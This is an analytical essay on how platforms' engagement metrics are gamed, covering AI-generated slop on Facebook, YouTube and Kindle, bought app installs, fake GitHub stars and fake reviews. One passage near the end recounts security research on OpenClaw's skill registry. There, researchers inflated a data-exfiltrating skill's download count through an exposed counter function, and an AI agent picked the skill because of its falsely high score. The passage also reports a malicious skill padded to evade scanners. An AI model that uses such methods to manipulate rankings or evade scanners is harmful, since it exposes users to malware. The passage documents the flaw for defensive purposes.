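The accounts' posts show traces of the search. In *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) noticed that Pages, Facebook's public profiles for businesses and creators, would post a few dozen images of snow carvings, then a few dozen of watermelon carvings, then plates of sushi. DFRLab, a research group that investigates online manipulation, found a similar pattern in war coverage by a network of 26 YouTube channels. Its report, *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026), describes several of the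 channels covering Armenia and Azerbaijan in the summer and autumn of 2025, then moving together to Ukraine, and in some cases on to Iran. DFRLab interprets this as testing themes for engagement. But the channels were also following the news, as any broadcaster would, so the coordinated timing is better evidence of a single operator than of an experiment.

### What one hit has to pay for

An operator can profit even when very few images succeed. In a hypothetical case, each image costs 5 cents to make and post, and a hit pays $100. The operator tries 20 themes with 50 images each. Nineteen themes produce no hits, and the twentieth produces two. The 1,000 images cost $50, and the two hits pay $200.

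1. The first round of 1,000 images costs $50. The good theme yields 50/25 = 2 hits on average, worth $200. The profit is $150, though 998 images failed.
2. The operator makes the next 1,000 images all in the good theme. They yield 40 hits, worth $4,000, for another $50.

The first round has about a 13% chance of finding nothing. If that happens, the operator has lost $50 and can try 20 more themes.

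The break-even success rate is the cost of an item divided by the payment for a hit:

| Cost per item | Hits needed to break even, at $100 a hit |
|---|---|
| 5 cents | 1 in 2,000 |
| $1 | 1 in 100 |
| $26 | about 1 in 4 |
| $150 | impossible, as each item costs more than a hit pays |

Someone paying $1 an image would lose $800 on the first round and make $3,000 on the second, so they would do better to let somebody else find the theme and then copy it. This is easy because the view counts are public. Copying on this scale does seem to happen. DiResta and Goldstein repeatedly found the same captions, such as "Made it with my own hands", on Pages with no visible connection to each other. One picture with that caption, showing Jesus as a crab worshipped by other crabs, received 209,000 reactions, comments and shares.

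The example overstates what the second round earns. In practice, a theme earns less as copies multiply and viewers tire of it, so producers have to keep looking for new ones.

### Facebook's image pages

DiResta and Goldstein studied 120 Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The median Page had 71,000 followers. One Page, which had once been about cooking, posted a picture of a kitchen that got 40 million views and was among the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023. The researchers found many of the Pages by searching for repeated captions, so the sample can't show how common such Pages were and probably over-represents careless ones.

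A change in Facebook's feed had made searching by volume much easier. Posts from Pages that a user did not follow rose from 8% of feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. If a feed mainly shows people posts from accounts they follow, a new account's posts reach almost nobody, however good they are. Recommending posts from strangers gives each post a chance to reach people even if the account has no followers.

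An existing audience still helped, and some operators got one by stealing a Page. Of the 120 Pages, 46 had changed their names, often from names about an unrelated subject. A touring band's Page with about 9,400 followers became "Life Nature" in December 2023 and gained more than 300,000 followers within about a week. DiResta and Goldstein found jumps like this suspicious because they came before any activity that could explain them, though a Page with fake followers can also have real viewers.

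In 2023 and early 2024, the spam Pages seem to have made their money from websites full of advertisements, which they linked to in the first comment under an image. But Facebook was also paying some creators directly. 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* opens with Gyan Abhishek, who made video tutorials in Hindi, pointing at an AI-generated picture of an emaciated old man covered in bugs. He told viewers that Facebook paid $100 for 1,000 likes and that American traffic paid best. He also said that a picture with 700 likes "must have earned $100", although at his own rate it would have earned $70. People who teach moneymaking schemes have reason to overstate the earnings, so his figures are better evidence of what newcomers expected than of what Facebook paid.

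Meta, Facebook's owner, responded mainly with rules about copying. In July 2025 it announced that it had acted against 500,000 accounts for spammy behaviour or fake engagement and removed about 10 million profiles that impersonated large creators, Search Engine Journal reported. In March 2026 it defined "original" content as material that a creator filmed or produced directly, or that adds something substantial to other people's work. Basic reaction videos and compilations now count as unoriginal, according to MediaPost's *Meta Defines 'Original' Content, Tests Protection Tools*. Facebook ranks such posts lower, which also reduces what they can earn.

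The definition doesn't fit the image pages very well. Tubefilter (2026) points out that Facebook does not class content as spam or low quality just because it is AI-generated. A new picture of a house shaped like a rooster doesn't copy anyone's post. If copying reduces an operator's reach and a new variant costs 5 cents to generate, the operator will generate new variants. The rule protects creators from theft, which was a real grievance, but operators can keep searching for whatever content gets rewarded.

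*Meta Is Cracking Down on Copycats and Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* (Ashfaq) reports that views of original Reels, Meta's short videos, roughly doubled in the second half of 2025 from the same period a year earlier. Meta presents this as evidence of success, but Meta decides which Reels are original, and the figure doesn't show how much of the original material is synthetic. Enforcement also harmed some users. After a run of mistaken account closures, more than 30,000 people signed a petition in 2025 asking Meta to stop closing accounts without offering human support (Gutelle, 2025).

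### YouTube and "inauthentic" channels

YouTube shares advertising revenue with channels in its Partner Program. On July 15, 2025, it renamed its "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content" and specified that the rule covers mass-produced videos. YouTube describes the change as a minor clarification and says such content was already ineligible for payment. Its policy requires creators to make videos for viewers' enjoyment or education "rather than for the sole purpose of getting views". YouTube can stop sharing revenue with an entire channel if it breaks the policy.

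Reviewers can't observe a creator's purpose, so in practice YouTube's policy depends on variety. A channel may earn money if an average viewer can clearly tell that its videos differ in substance. Templated videos with minimal variation fail, including AI-generated ones that add nothing of the creator's own. This test works against a channel that posts the same slideshow 500 times, but it is less effective against one that uses a model to write 500 different scripts. For that case, YouTube has to rely on a vaguer criterion in the same policy, whether the content is "easily replicable at scale".

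The size of the business is known only from outside estimates. In late 2025, Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software, examined the 100 most popular channels in each country, 15,000 in all, and found 278 that posted only AI-generated videos. Together, these channels had more than 63 billion views and might be earning about $117 million a year (Dömös, 2026, *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat*). The top one, an Indian channel about an animated monkey, had 2.07 billion views and estimated earnings of $4.25 million a year (Kapwing, *AI Slop Report*). The ten highest earners took an estimated $33.6 million (The Decoder), or about 29% of the total. We would expect this pattern if many people tried and a few earned a lot, but Kapwing's sample leaves out the channels that failed because it covers only each country's top 100.

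By January 2026, YouTube had removed or emptied 16 of these channels, which together had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, according to Kapwing's count as reported by Net Influencer. If all 16 were in the original survey, they accounted for about 7.5% of its views. That same month, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said fighting low-quality AI video was a priority for the year and promised to support good AI content, according to Bloomberg Government's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026). Tubefilter (2026) found that the genre was still prevalent after the removals.

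The war channels bear this out. On March 23, 2026, 23 of the 26 were still active, and as some disappeared during DFRLab's research, others with the same signs of AI production appeared. Their lifetime total of 1.8 billion views may include views of older, unrelated videos, because some of the channels predate 2025 and may have changed hands. More than half of the total belongs to one channel. DFRLab could not tell whether the operators were in the Partner Program, but it did see advertisements on the videos. YouTube earns money from those advertisements regardless of who made the video.

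In July 2026 YouTube named three kinds of material that can stop a channel from earning: low-quality repetitive videos, emotionally manipulative ones, and AI-generated characters discussing sensitive topics. *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」！鎖定 AI 公式化與情緒操弄影片，收緊營利規則* (TechNews, 2026) describes this as a tightening of the rules, but YouTube again called it a clarification, according to *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid* (Southern, 2026).

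Six weeks later, reporters showed that the business depended little on synthetic faces. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, described channels where actors posed as independent political commentators and read scripts. One video, about the mayor of New York panicking over Taylor Swift, passed 474,000 views. According to The Next Web, researchers at Riddance AI, who took part in the investigation, found a related job listing that offered actors $26 a script and required them to supply their own camera and lights. YouTube automatically labels AI-generated video, but not video of a real person reading an AI-written script.

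The actor, at $26, is by far the largest cost in the operation, but the search is still profitable. If YouTube paid $2 per thousand views (an assumed rate), a video would cover the actor's fee at 13,000 views, and the Taylor Swift video would have covered 36 such fees. The day after the report came out, YouTube terminated 20 channels for spam, the 13 in the report and seven related ones (Tani and Massara, 2026, *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’*). YouTube had presumably had access to the same videos for months.

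Google researchers Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) have since described a system that looks for groups of coordinated accounts and removes them together. In *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, they argue that checks on individual videos fail when AI makes every variant unique. Outlook Respawn reports that the system removed 130,000 channels in six months from a large video platform. Google has not confirmed that the platform is YouTube.

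In its most recent change, YouTube began excluding fully AI-generated tracks from music subscription payouts in December 2026, according to *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026). The exclusion applies whether the listeners are bots or people, so such a track will earn nothing from subscriptions even if it has a million real fans. YouTube will have to decide how much human work makes a track less than "fully" AI-generated.

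### Pages read on Kindle Unlimited

Kindle Unlimited subscribers pay Amazon a flat monthly fee and borrow as many e-books as they like. Since 2015 Amazon has divided a monthly fund among authors by the number of pages subscribers read. Before that it paid per borrowed book, which favoured pamphlets. Pages read is a much better proxy for value, because bored readers stop reading.

Authors soon found that Amazon's software, at first, recorded only the furthest point a reader had reached, not the pages in between. Page-stuffers padded the back of a book with old stories or filler, then put a link at the front that took the reader to the end. At an illustrative rate of 0.45 cents a page, a 3,000-page stuffed book would earn $13.50 from a real reader who had read perhaps ten pages, while a 300-page novel would earn $1.35 from someone who read all of it.

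AI made it easy to write whole books instead of padding them. In June 2023 the romance author Caitlyn Lynch looked through Amazon's top 100 e-books in teen and young adult contemporary romance and counted 19 genuine ones. She thought the rest were AI-written nonsense used for click farming. If she was right about the click farming, those books belong in the same category as Smith's songs, because their readers were fake too.

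That September Amazon limited each author to three new titles a day. It said it had not seen a spike in publishing numbers, and it had already begun requiring authors to tell it when a book contained AI-generated text, images or translations (Authors Guild, 2023). Amazon had previously had a looser limit, which it would not disclose, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Restricts Authors to Self-Publishing Three Books a Day*. ALLi, an association of self-publishing authors, saw the cap as an attempt to stop people from uploading large numbers of books and "seeing what sticks".

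Amazon's cap of three titles a day still allows each account over a thousand a year. It doesn't restrict honest authors and it stops the crudest bulk uploading, but an operator with ten accounts can still publish about 11,000 books a year. How well the cap works therefore depends on how hard it is to open a second account. Amazon can check for duplicate accounts more easily than a music service can check its listeners, because it needs to know where to send authors' money.

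### X and TikTok

X, formerly Twitter, began sharing advertising revenue with its users in 2023. At first it paid for ads shown among the replies to a post, so a post that started an argument earned more than one that people read and agreed with. Sherwood News' *Meta, like Twitter, is also paying people to generate AI slop* noted in 2024 that X's scheme had attracted the same sort of business as Facebook's bonuses, and that people in Vietnam were among those working for the payments. Late that year X began paying instead for engagement from its paying subscribers. This raised the cost of faking an audience but did little about cheap content that real subscribers reply to.

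TikTok's main programme pays only for original videos longer than a minute, from accounts that already have at least 10,000 followers. The follower threshold matters more here than the length, because video generators can easily produce longer videos. Someone who spreads a search for popular content across a hundred new accounts earns nothing from any account until it reaches the threshold. Thresholds like this also make established accounts worth stealing or buying. TikTok and Facebook both apply their ordinary content rules to AI-generated posts rather than treating them as a separate category for enforcement, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' policies.

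### Whether this is gaming at all

One defense of these videos is that people do watch them, so the complaint is about taste. Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views* (2025) uses Mark Lawrence I Garilao's AI-generated videos about an adventurous kitten to illustrate a genre that earns advertising money. If viewers enjoy the kitten, the videos' view counts measure what YouTube wants them to measure. Publishers and television studios have also always made many things and repeated the ones that sell. YouTube itself supplies AI tools to creators and confirms that channels using AI can earn money, in a statement quoted in AdTech Today's *YouTube Updates Monetization Policy to Address Inauthentic Content*.

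The defence fails where the view depends on a false belief. In January 2026, one of the war channels falsely reported that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. Someone who watched to learn about the war came away misinformed. This is gaming, because the view count rose while the value to viewers it was meant to measure fell. Facebook users who congratulated an AI-generated child on an AI-generated painting are a milder case. They may have enjoyed the moment, but they were responding to a child who did not exist.

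Most of the genre falls between the kitten and the port, with viewers neither deceived about anything important nor obviously pleased. A view is weak evidence that someone wanted one of these videos, because the feed chose it. Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and found that 104 of the first 500 short videos were AI-generated. One account is a tiny sample, but it had no viewing history, so its owner can hardly have asked for them. Views from small children are even weaker evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 200 organisations wrote to YouTube in 2026 about AI videos for children, arguing that no policy would be enough while the videos made money.

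What people say they want differs from what they click on. PPC Land quotes YouTube as describing mass-produced videos as something "viewers often consider spam", though such videos would not be worth making if viewers always skipped them. The best evidence concerns posts by humans. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users about posts from their engagement-based feed and from a chronological one. Users slightly preferred the engagement-based selection overall, but they did not prefer the political posts in it. Clicks are therefore a fair guide to what people want in general but a bad one for material that provokes them, as the actors' scripts and the pictures of starving children were meant to do.

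That leaves a good deal of synthetic content that can't be classified by views alone, and YouTube has started asking viewers directly. It is testing a survey in which they rate videos for AI slop on a five-point scale, according to Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*. These ratings will also be a proxy, because they measure how a video seems to have been made. A viewer who dislikes anonymous narration over stock footage may give a low rating to a video that a person spent a week making. Human creators who never appear on camera already complain that YouTube's algorithm favours channels with a visible host, though an operator can hire a host for $26.

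## App-store charts and software download counts

A place on an app store's chart earns a developer no money directly, so gaming the chart is a form of advertising. Whether it pays depends on how many real users the app gains while it is near the top.

### What the charts count

Neither Apple nor Google publishes its app-ranking formula. Apple's *Learn more about search results and ranking* lists some of the factors used to rank apps, including downloads, launch date, and the number and quality of ratings and reviews, but gives no weights. Google says that popularity heavily influences its Top Charts but does not define popularity.

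Firms infer the rest by comparing published ranks with their own estimates of downloads. Apptopia, an analytics firm, says in *App store rank explained* that the free charts probably ranked apps by downloads until about 2014 but no longer do. It believes rank now reflects both the number of downloads and how fast they are growing (its *Store Ranks* covers both stores). Apple seems to have added ratings to its formula in the summer of 2013. MacRumors' *Apple Implementing Changes to App Store Rankings to Promote Better App Discovery* (2013) describes apps with four or more stars rising without a matching rise in downloads, while badly rated apps fell.

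A chart of all-time downloads would barely change from one year to the next, so a store that wants people to find new apps has to favour recent installs. That also makes the chart easier to game, because a new app has to match only its rivals' installs from the last few days. The analytics firm Sensor Tower, quoted in 9to5Mac's *The seven things it takes to get an app to the top*, estimated that reaching the top still took 114,000 downloads a day in 2019 and later about 156,000.

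A burst of bought installs can lead to lasting real ones. As an invented example, suppose an app gets 2,000 installs a day but needs 20,000 to enter the top 50. The developer buys the other 18,000 at 6 cents each, for $1,080 a day, and the app enters the chart.

- If the place brings in 18,000 or more extra real installs a day, the developer can stop buying and the app stays where it is.
- If it brings in 10,000, the developer has to go on buying 8,000 a day. That costs $480, or about 5 cents for each real user the chart delivers.

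The second outcome is better than it sounds, because 5 cents is a very low price for a real user. That outcome is harder to achieve with a bad app when the ranking counts ratings and use, because disappointed visitors leave and lower the app's rank.

### Bots, paid installers and misled users

A developer can buy installs from bots or pay people who install the app on their own phones only for the fee. Misleading advertising brings in people who then find that the app doesn't do what the advertisement promised.

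Bot installs, paid installs and installs by misled users differ in how easily a store can detect them. Bot installs come from suspicious accounts and devices, and a store that spots them can subtract them from the count. Paid installers have ordinary phones and accounts, but they tend to drop the app once they are paid. A misled user's install passes any technical test because the false claim was in an advertisement on another service. The store may learn of it only from complaints, bad ratings or the press.

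### Paid installs on Google Play in 2019

The best evidence on paid installers is now seven years old. In *Understanding Incentivized Mobile App Installs on Google Play Store*, Farooqi, Feal and colleagues (2020) studied the trade first by buying installs and then by observing it. Developers paid a platform to advertise offers such as "Install and Reach level 10". The platform passed these offers to apps whose users earned money by completing them, and each intermediary took a cut. Apple banned the practice, but Google allowed it as long as nobody used it to manipulate the store's metrics.

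The researchers published a simple app for recording voice memos and ordered 500 installs from each of three platforms. They received 1,679 installs in total, and two of the platforms delivered theirs within two hours. Google Play's public install count for the app rose from zero to over 1,000. No one else was installing the app at the time, so the purchased installs caused the increase. A day after installation, only seven people pressed the record button, the app's only function.

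A few of these installs came from emulators or cloud servers, and 18 came from modified phones sharing one Wi-Fi network. Most seem to have come from people working for small sums. On the cheapest platform, 98% of the users whose phones the researchers could check had another app with a word like "money", "reward" or "cash" in its name.

For the second part, they wrote software that scrolled through the offers in eight of these money-earning apps and captured the data behind them, using connections in eight countries. From March to June 2019 they recorded 2,126 offers for 922 apps on seven platforms. Almost half the offers required only installing and opening an app, and paid an average of 6 cents. The developer paid somewhat more because of the cuts, but an install through ordinary advertising cost $1.22. Offers that required some use of the app paid 52 cents on average, and those that required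 a purchase paid $2.98.

The researchers then compared the advertised apps with up to 300 others. Five of the platforms vetted developers, while two took almost anyone.

| Apps | Public install count rose | Entered a top chart |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised on vetting platforms | 12% | 7.5% |
| Advertised on the other platforms | 16% | 2.5% |
| Comparison apps | 2% | 3.1% |

Only the apps on vetting platforms reached the charts noticeably more often than the comparison apps. Offers for these apps were also more likely to require some use of the app, which is consistent with the charts taking use into account. The game World on Fire appeared in the top-grossing chart a few days after a campaign that paid people to make any purchase in it. If a store starts counting use, developers can pay people to use their apps, though this costs nearly nine times as much as paying for installs alone.

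These results are correlations. A developer who pays for installs is probably advertising in other ways too, and that may explain the results, as Farooqi and colleagues acknowledge. The chart result is also based on only 24 of 320 apps on vetting platforms and 8 of 261 comparison apps. Google shows install counts in bands, so an app with 100 installs needs only a few hundred more to move up, while one with a million needs millions. The median app on the two less strict platforms had 100 or 1,000 installs, and the comparison apps included some with over a billion. Small apps would have moved up more often even without paid installs, so the eightfold difference probably overstates the effect.

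Some developers may not have known about the offers. The researchers wrote to the developers of 136 popular apps, and the three who replied all said they were unaware of the offers and were being defrauded. One had hired marketing firms to find ordinary users, and such a firm could have kept the difference between $1.22 and a few cents. Google took little visible action. During the study, install counts fell for 2% of the apps on the less strict platforms and for none of the apps on the vetting platforms.

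### Freecash

Freecash, an app owned by the Berlin company Almedia, pays people to reach levels or spend money in mobile games. The games' publishers pay Almedia. In early 2026, Freecash became one of the most downloaded apps in the United States.

*The App That Tricked TikTok To The Top of the App Store* (Ariel, 2026) gives estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures of Freecash downloads for the two stores combined, which rose from 876,000 in October 2025 to 5.5 million in January and almost 6 million in February. Freecash reached No. 2 on the US App Store and stayed in the top five nearly every day for more than 50 days.

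Misleading advertisements helped the app get there. Malwarebytes' *Get paid to scroll TikTok?* (2026) describes TikTok advertisements that looked like job offers and promised up to $35 an hour for watching videos. People who installed the app found a list of games, some of which paid one cent for a few minutes of play a day. TikTok removed some of the advertisements for financial misrepresentation. Almedia does not dispute that the advertisements were misleading. It blames affiliates, outsiders who earn a commission for bringing in users, and says it has expelled one.

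About three months later, on April 13, Apple removed the app after a reporter asked for comment, according to TechCrunch's *How the rewards app Freecash scammed its way to the top* (2026). Apple cited rules against scams and misleading marketing. Google removed the Android version within days. Google restored the app on May 7 and Apple did so on June 17, PPC Land (2026) reported.

The claims about bots and fake ratings are much weaker. TechCrunch refers to "possible fake ratings" and the "apparent use of bots", and Almedia denies using bots or paying for reviews. Apple's reasons for removing Freecash, as reported in 9to5Mac's *Apple pulls fake Ledger app and Freecash in rough day*, included neither accusation. The app's 4.7-star rating doesn't prove that ratings were faked, since an app that pays its users could get good ratings honestly.

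How Freecash got into the store is also disputed. Apple had removed an earlier version in June 2024, and the one that topped the charts was a Cypriot company's app that had been renamed. TechCrunch suggests this may have been a way around a ban. Almedia says it bought the app and rebuilt it after Apple changed its rules in mid-2025 to allow rewards for actions inside other apps.

Almedia's best argument against the bot allegation is how much it spent. It claims an advertising budget of over $300 million a year, according to PPC Land (2026), including more than $100 million on acquiring users in 2026. About 19 million people joined in 2026 before the removal, which works out at over $5 each. A company relying on bots would not need to spend nearly that much. But the figures are Almedia's own, and a large advertising budget doesn't rule out the use of some bots.

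The budget also makes it hard to tell how much the chart itself contributed. Downloads kept rising in February, after TikTok had removed some of the advertisements. On April 10 the app was still No. 7, although downloads were about half their February rate. This is roughly what we would expect if a burst of misled users had raised Freecash's rank and the rank then attracted others, but continued television and online advertising could produce the same result without the chart.

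Freecash may also move other apps up the charts. Apple lets an app reward users for actions inside other apps but doesn't let it force them to download those apps. One product manager, commenting on Almedia's statement, pointed out that users who don't have a game must install it before they can complete an action in it. The game's publisher is then paying for an install and some play, much as developers did on Google Play in 2019.

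### Apple's fraud figures

Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) gives the company's totals for 2025, and Apple's *The App Store prevented more than $9 billion in fraudulent transactions* (2025) gives its totals for 2024.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent customer account creations rejected | 711 million | 1.1 billion |
| Existing customer accounts deactivated | nearly 129 million | 40.4 million |
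| Fraudulent ratings and reviews removed or blocked | 143 million of 1.2 billion | nearly 195 million of 1.3 billion |
| Apps removed from or kept off charts | 7,400 | 11,500 |
| Apps removed from or kept out of search results | nearly 9,500 | nearly 7,800 |

By Apple's count, about 15% of the ratings and reviews it processed in 2025 were fraudulent, up from 12%. A platform's count of the fakes it caught can't show that the danger is increasing, though heise online's *Apple on App Store fraud numbers* (2026) takes Apple's totals as a sign that it is. A script that tries to open a million accounts adds a million to the table's first row, even if it would never have succeeded in opening one, so a few persistent operators could account for much of the increase. Deactivations fell by more than two-thirds, which is no easier to interpret.

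Apple also does not estimate how many apps reached the charts through bought installs without being caught. An app like Freecash would hardly show up in the account figures, because most of those who followed its advertisements were real people with real accounts.

### Stars on GitHub

On GitHub, where most open-source software is developed, users can give a project a star to show approval or to bookmark it. Developers consult star counts when choosing software to build on, and some investors look at them when judging a start-up. Sellers offer stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100.

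He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched the site's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns. One was an account that starred a single repository and did almost nothing else. The other was a group of accounts that starred the same repositories at about the same time. A group had to include at least 50 accounts and at least 10 repositories, with each repository getting stars from at least half the accounts within 30 days. A seller who promises quick delivery can hardly avoid both patterns. The search found 6.0 million suspected fake stars.

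A project with fake stars may not have bought them, because sellers' accounts also star well-known projects as cover. The researchers therefore counted a repository as having a fake-star campaign only if suspected fakes made up over 10% of its all-time stars and, in at least one month, it gained more than 50 of them and they made up over half of that month's stars. This left 18,617 repositories. In July 2024, the worst month, one in six of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a campaign.

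No list of confirmed fake stars exists to check these results against, but the method found 81% of the repositories in a malware campaign that others had already exposed. By January 2025, 90% of the 18,617 flagged repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. The researchers still call the stars "suspected" and point out that a method that was right 99% of the time would wrongly flag about 180 projects.

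Fake stars did little to attract real ones. In the researchers' statistical model, a 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, 0.03% more the month after, and slightly fewer after that. The first month's effect was about a fifth that of real stars. Visitors may have noticed that a project with hundreds of stars had no discussion or outside contributors. Maintainers who buy stars may also be bad at building a following anyway, as He and colleagues suggest.

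The difference from app charts may be partly because so few of these projects got onto a chart. Only 78 of the 18,617 appeared on GitHub's Trending page, in an archive covering five programming languages. The researchers credit GitHub's ranking algorithm with filtering out the rest, which may be partly right, but 84% of the repositories were active for less than ten days, and a batch of 50 stars might not have been enough to trend anyway.

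Ten days is long enough to spread malware. Many of the deleted repositories had names that promised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and the researchers infer that most were traps. They could not inspect the deleted files, but similar repositories that were still online support the inference. One of them, which posed as a blockchain application and stole its users' cryptocurrency, had 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspected fakes. Bought stars can still help a thief despite the finding that they stop working within two months, because a high star count has to reassure a visitor only once.

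### Download counts for AI-agent skills

Inflated download counts also mislead people who install software for AI agents. OpenClaw is a program that lets an AI agent act on its owner's computer. Its public registry, ClawHub, hosts "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that teach the agent a task such as managing a calendar. Anyone can publish a skill, and skills with more downloads rank higher in search results.

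The Stack reported that the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly raised his own skill's download count to over 4,000 in early 2026 by repeatedly sending the registry the same request. By March the normal download route had limits, and it counted repeated downloads of a skill by the same user within an hour only once. Researchers at the security company Silverfort found a way around these limits. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* explains that the function that increased the counter was public by mistake, so anyone could call it directly and raise any skill's count without logging in or downloading anything. This method costs less than even the cheapest bot install because it requires neither an account nor a device.

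Researchers published a working email and calendar skill with a hidden script that sent them the user's name and network domain. They sent more than 20,000 download requests for the skill, and within minutes it ranked first in its category. Over the next six days it ran about 3,900 times, in more than 50 cities and at several public companies.

The 3,900 figure counts runs, and one agent may run a skill many times, so fewer people were probably affected. The researchers also did not publish a second copy with an uninflated count for comparison. Still, a new skill from an unknown publisher would normally attract few users in its first week, so the inflated count is by far the most likely explanation for so many runs.

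They also asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for managing email and calendars. It picked theirs, saying that it had the highest score. The registry calculates that score partly from downloads, so the agent was relying on the same false number as the human users, but unlike them it had no chance to question why the publisher was unknown.

OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw within a day of Silverfort's report on March 16. By then, ClawHub had begun scanning skills for malicious code, a check that doesn't depend on popularity. But Unit 42, a security research group, found five malicious skills there between February and May. The publisher of one had padded its file until it was too big for the scanners.

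## Star ratings and fake reviews

Play counts and install counts only go up, and each new play or install adds the same amount. A star rating is an average, so a new review can raise or lower it, and the size of the change depends on how many reviews came before.

### The arithmetic of an average

Suppose a product has N reviews averaging A stars and its seller wants the page to show T. The existing reviews fall short of the target by N × (T − A) stars in total, and each fake five-star review brings 5 − T stars more than the target needs. The number of fakes required is therefore

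n = N × (T − A) ÷ (5 − T), rounded up.

A product with 100 reviews averaging 3.8 stars needs 72 fake five-star reviews to reach 4.3. With the same starting average, a product with 10 reviews needs 8, and one with 1,000 needs 715. Ratings are therefore cheapest to fake for new products. On a chart ranked by installs, however, a newcomer has to buy enough installs to match its established rivals.

The price also climbs steeply near the top. For the product with 100 reviews:

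| Target rating | Fake five-star reviews needed |
|---|---|
| 4.0 | 20 |
| 4.3 | 72 |
| 4.5 | 140 |
| 4.8 | 500 |
| 5.0 | no number is enough |

A bought rating also doesn't last. If another 100 honest buyers rate the product as the first 100 did, its average falls back from 4.3 to 4.1.

Rivals can lower a product's average rating with fake reviews, but they can't lower a play count by adding fake plays. For a product rated 4.3, a one-star review is 3.3 stars below the average and a five-star review is only 0.7 above it. Undoing one fake one-star review therefore takes five fake five-star reviews, however many reviews the product already has.

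### What a purchase check adds to the cost

Many shops label reviews as verified when the reviewer bought the product, and a shop can also give those reviews more weight. If an unverified review counts for a fifth as much as a verified one, the seller who needed 72 fake reviews now needs 358. The seller could instead have each fake reviewer buy the product, but that costs money and leaves a payment record.

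A fake review costs the seller less than it seems to, because the seller gets back most of the money it refunds to the reviewer. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) calculates the cost on Amazon. The seller refunds the reviewer and receives the price from Amazon minus a commission, so it loses the cost of the product, the sales tax and the fees. For a $25 item that costs $15 to make, with an 8% commission, one fake review costs about $19. A real sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 extra sales. If the item costs $20 to make, the review has to bring in 8.1. A shoddy product that is cheaper to make than a good one but sells for the same price therefore recovers the cost of a fake review in fewer sales.

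At $19 each, the 72 fakes cost about $1,400 and the 8 fakes about $155. Where the product is free, a purchase check adds almost nothing to the cost of a fake review. Martens and Maalej (2019), in *Towards Understanding and Detecting Fake Reviews in App Stores*, found 43 providers of fake app reviews. Nine were exchanges, where a developer earned a credit by writing a fake review of someone else's app and spent it on a fake review of their own app.

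He and colleagues argue that purchase checks make attacks on rivals unlikely, because the attacker pays the rival's full price and shares the benefit with every other competitor. The price is a weaker deterrent than it seems. A one-star review of a rival's $25 product costs about $27 including tax and fees, while raising one's own 4.3 rating by as much as that review lowers the rival's takes almost five fake reviews at $19 each. The shared benefit is a better reason. Someone selling one humidifier among hundreds gains little when a single rival loses sales, though a hotel has more to gain when another on the same street loses business.

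### Hotels and restaurants

*Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared the reviews of 2,931 American hotels on two sites in October 2011. TripAdvisor accepted reviews from anyone, while Expedia accepted them only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through its site in the previous six months.

The average hotel had 3.52 stars on TripAdvisor and 3.95 on Expedia, but that gap could mean only that the two sites had different users, so the researchers looked at whether it varied with a hotel's reasons to cheat. They expected the most cheating from independent hotels with small owners, since a large company puts all its hotels at risk when one gets caught. For example, after it came out that an executive at an Irish hotel had solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning on that hotel and removed reviews of other hotels in the same group.

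The reviews matched this expectation. An independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel within half a kilometre of such an independent hotel had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. The average hotel had 120 reviews, so either difference would change its rating by roughly a tenth of a star.

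This method does not identify individual fake reviews. It assumes that TripAdvisor and Expedia users feel the same way about independent hotels. If TripAdvisor users liked independents better, that could explain the extra praise, but it would not easily explain why hotels next to independents got worse reviews.

Luca and Zervas (2016) studied Yelp in *Fake It Till You Make It*, using reviews rejected by the site's filter as a proxy for fakes. Rejected reviews were more common for restaurants that were independent, had low ratings or had more nearby competitors. The filter's mistakes carry over into these results, but the hotel study reached the same conclusions about independence and nearby competition using quite different methods.

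### Amazon sellers who recruited on Facebook

He and colleagues observed the trade in fake reviews directly by sending research assistants into the private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. On a typical day in 2020, about 23 such groups were active, with an average of 16,000 members each. Sellers told members to find the product by searching for keywords, wait ten days after buying it, and post a detailed five-star review with photos. Once the review was up, the seller refunded the purchase through PayPal. For about 15% of products, sellers also offered a cash payment, which averaged $6.24. In many cases the reviewer never opened the product.

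The assistants identified roughly 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020, and the researchers tracked them on Amazon before, during and after their campaigns. The number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. The average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 to a peak of 4.5, then fell back within two to four weeks. Sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20, and declined once recruiting stopped. The products kept their improved position in search results for at least two months after the campaign, so Amazon's search ranking adjusted more slowly than shoppers' behavior.

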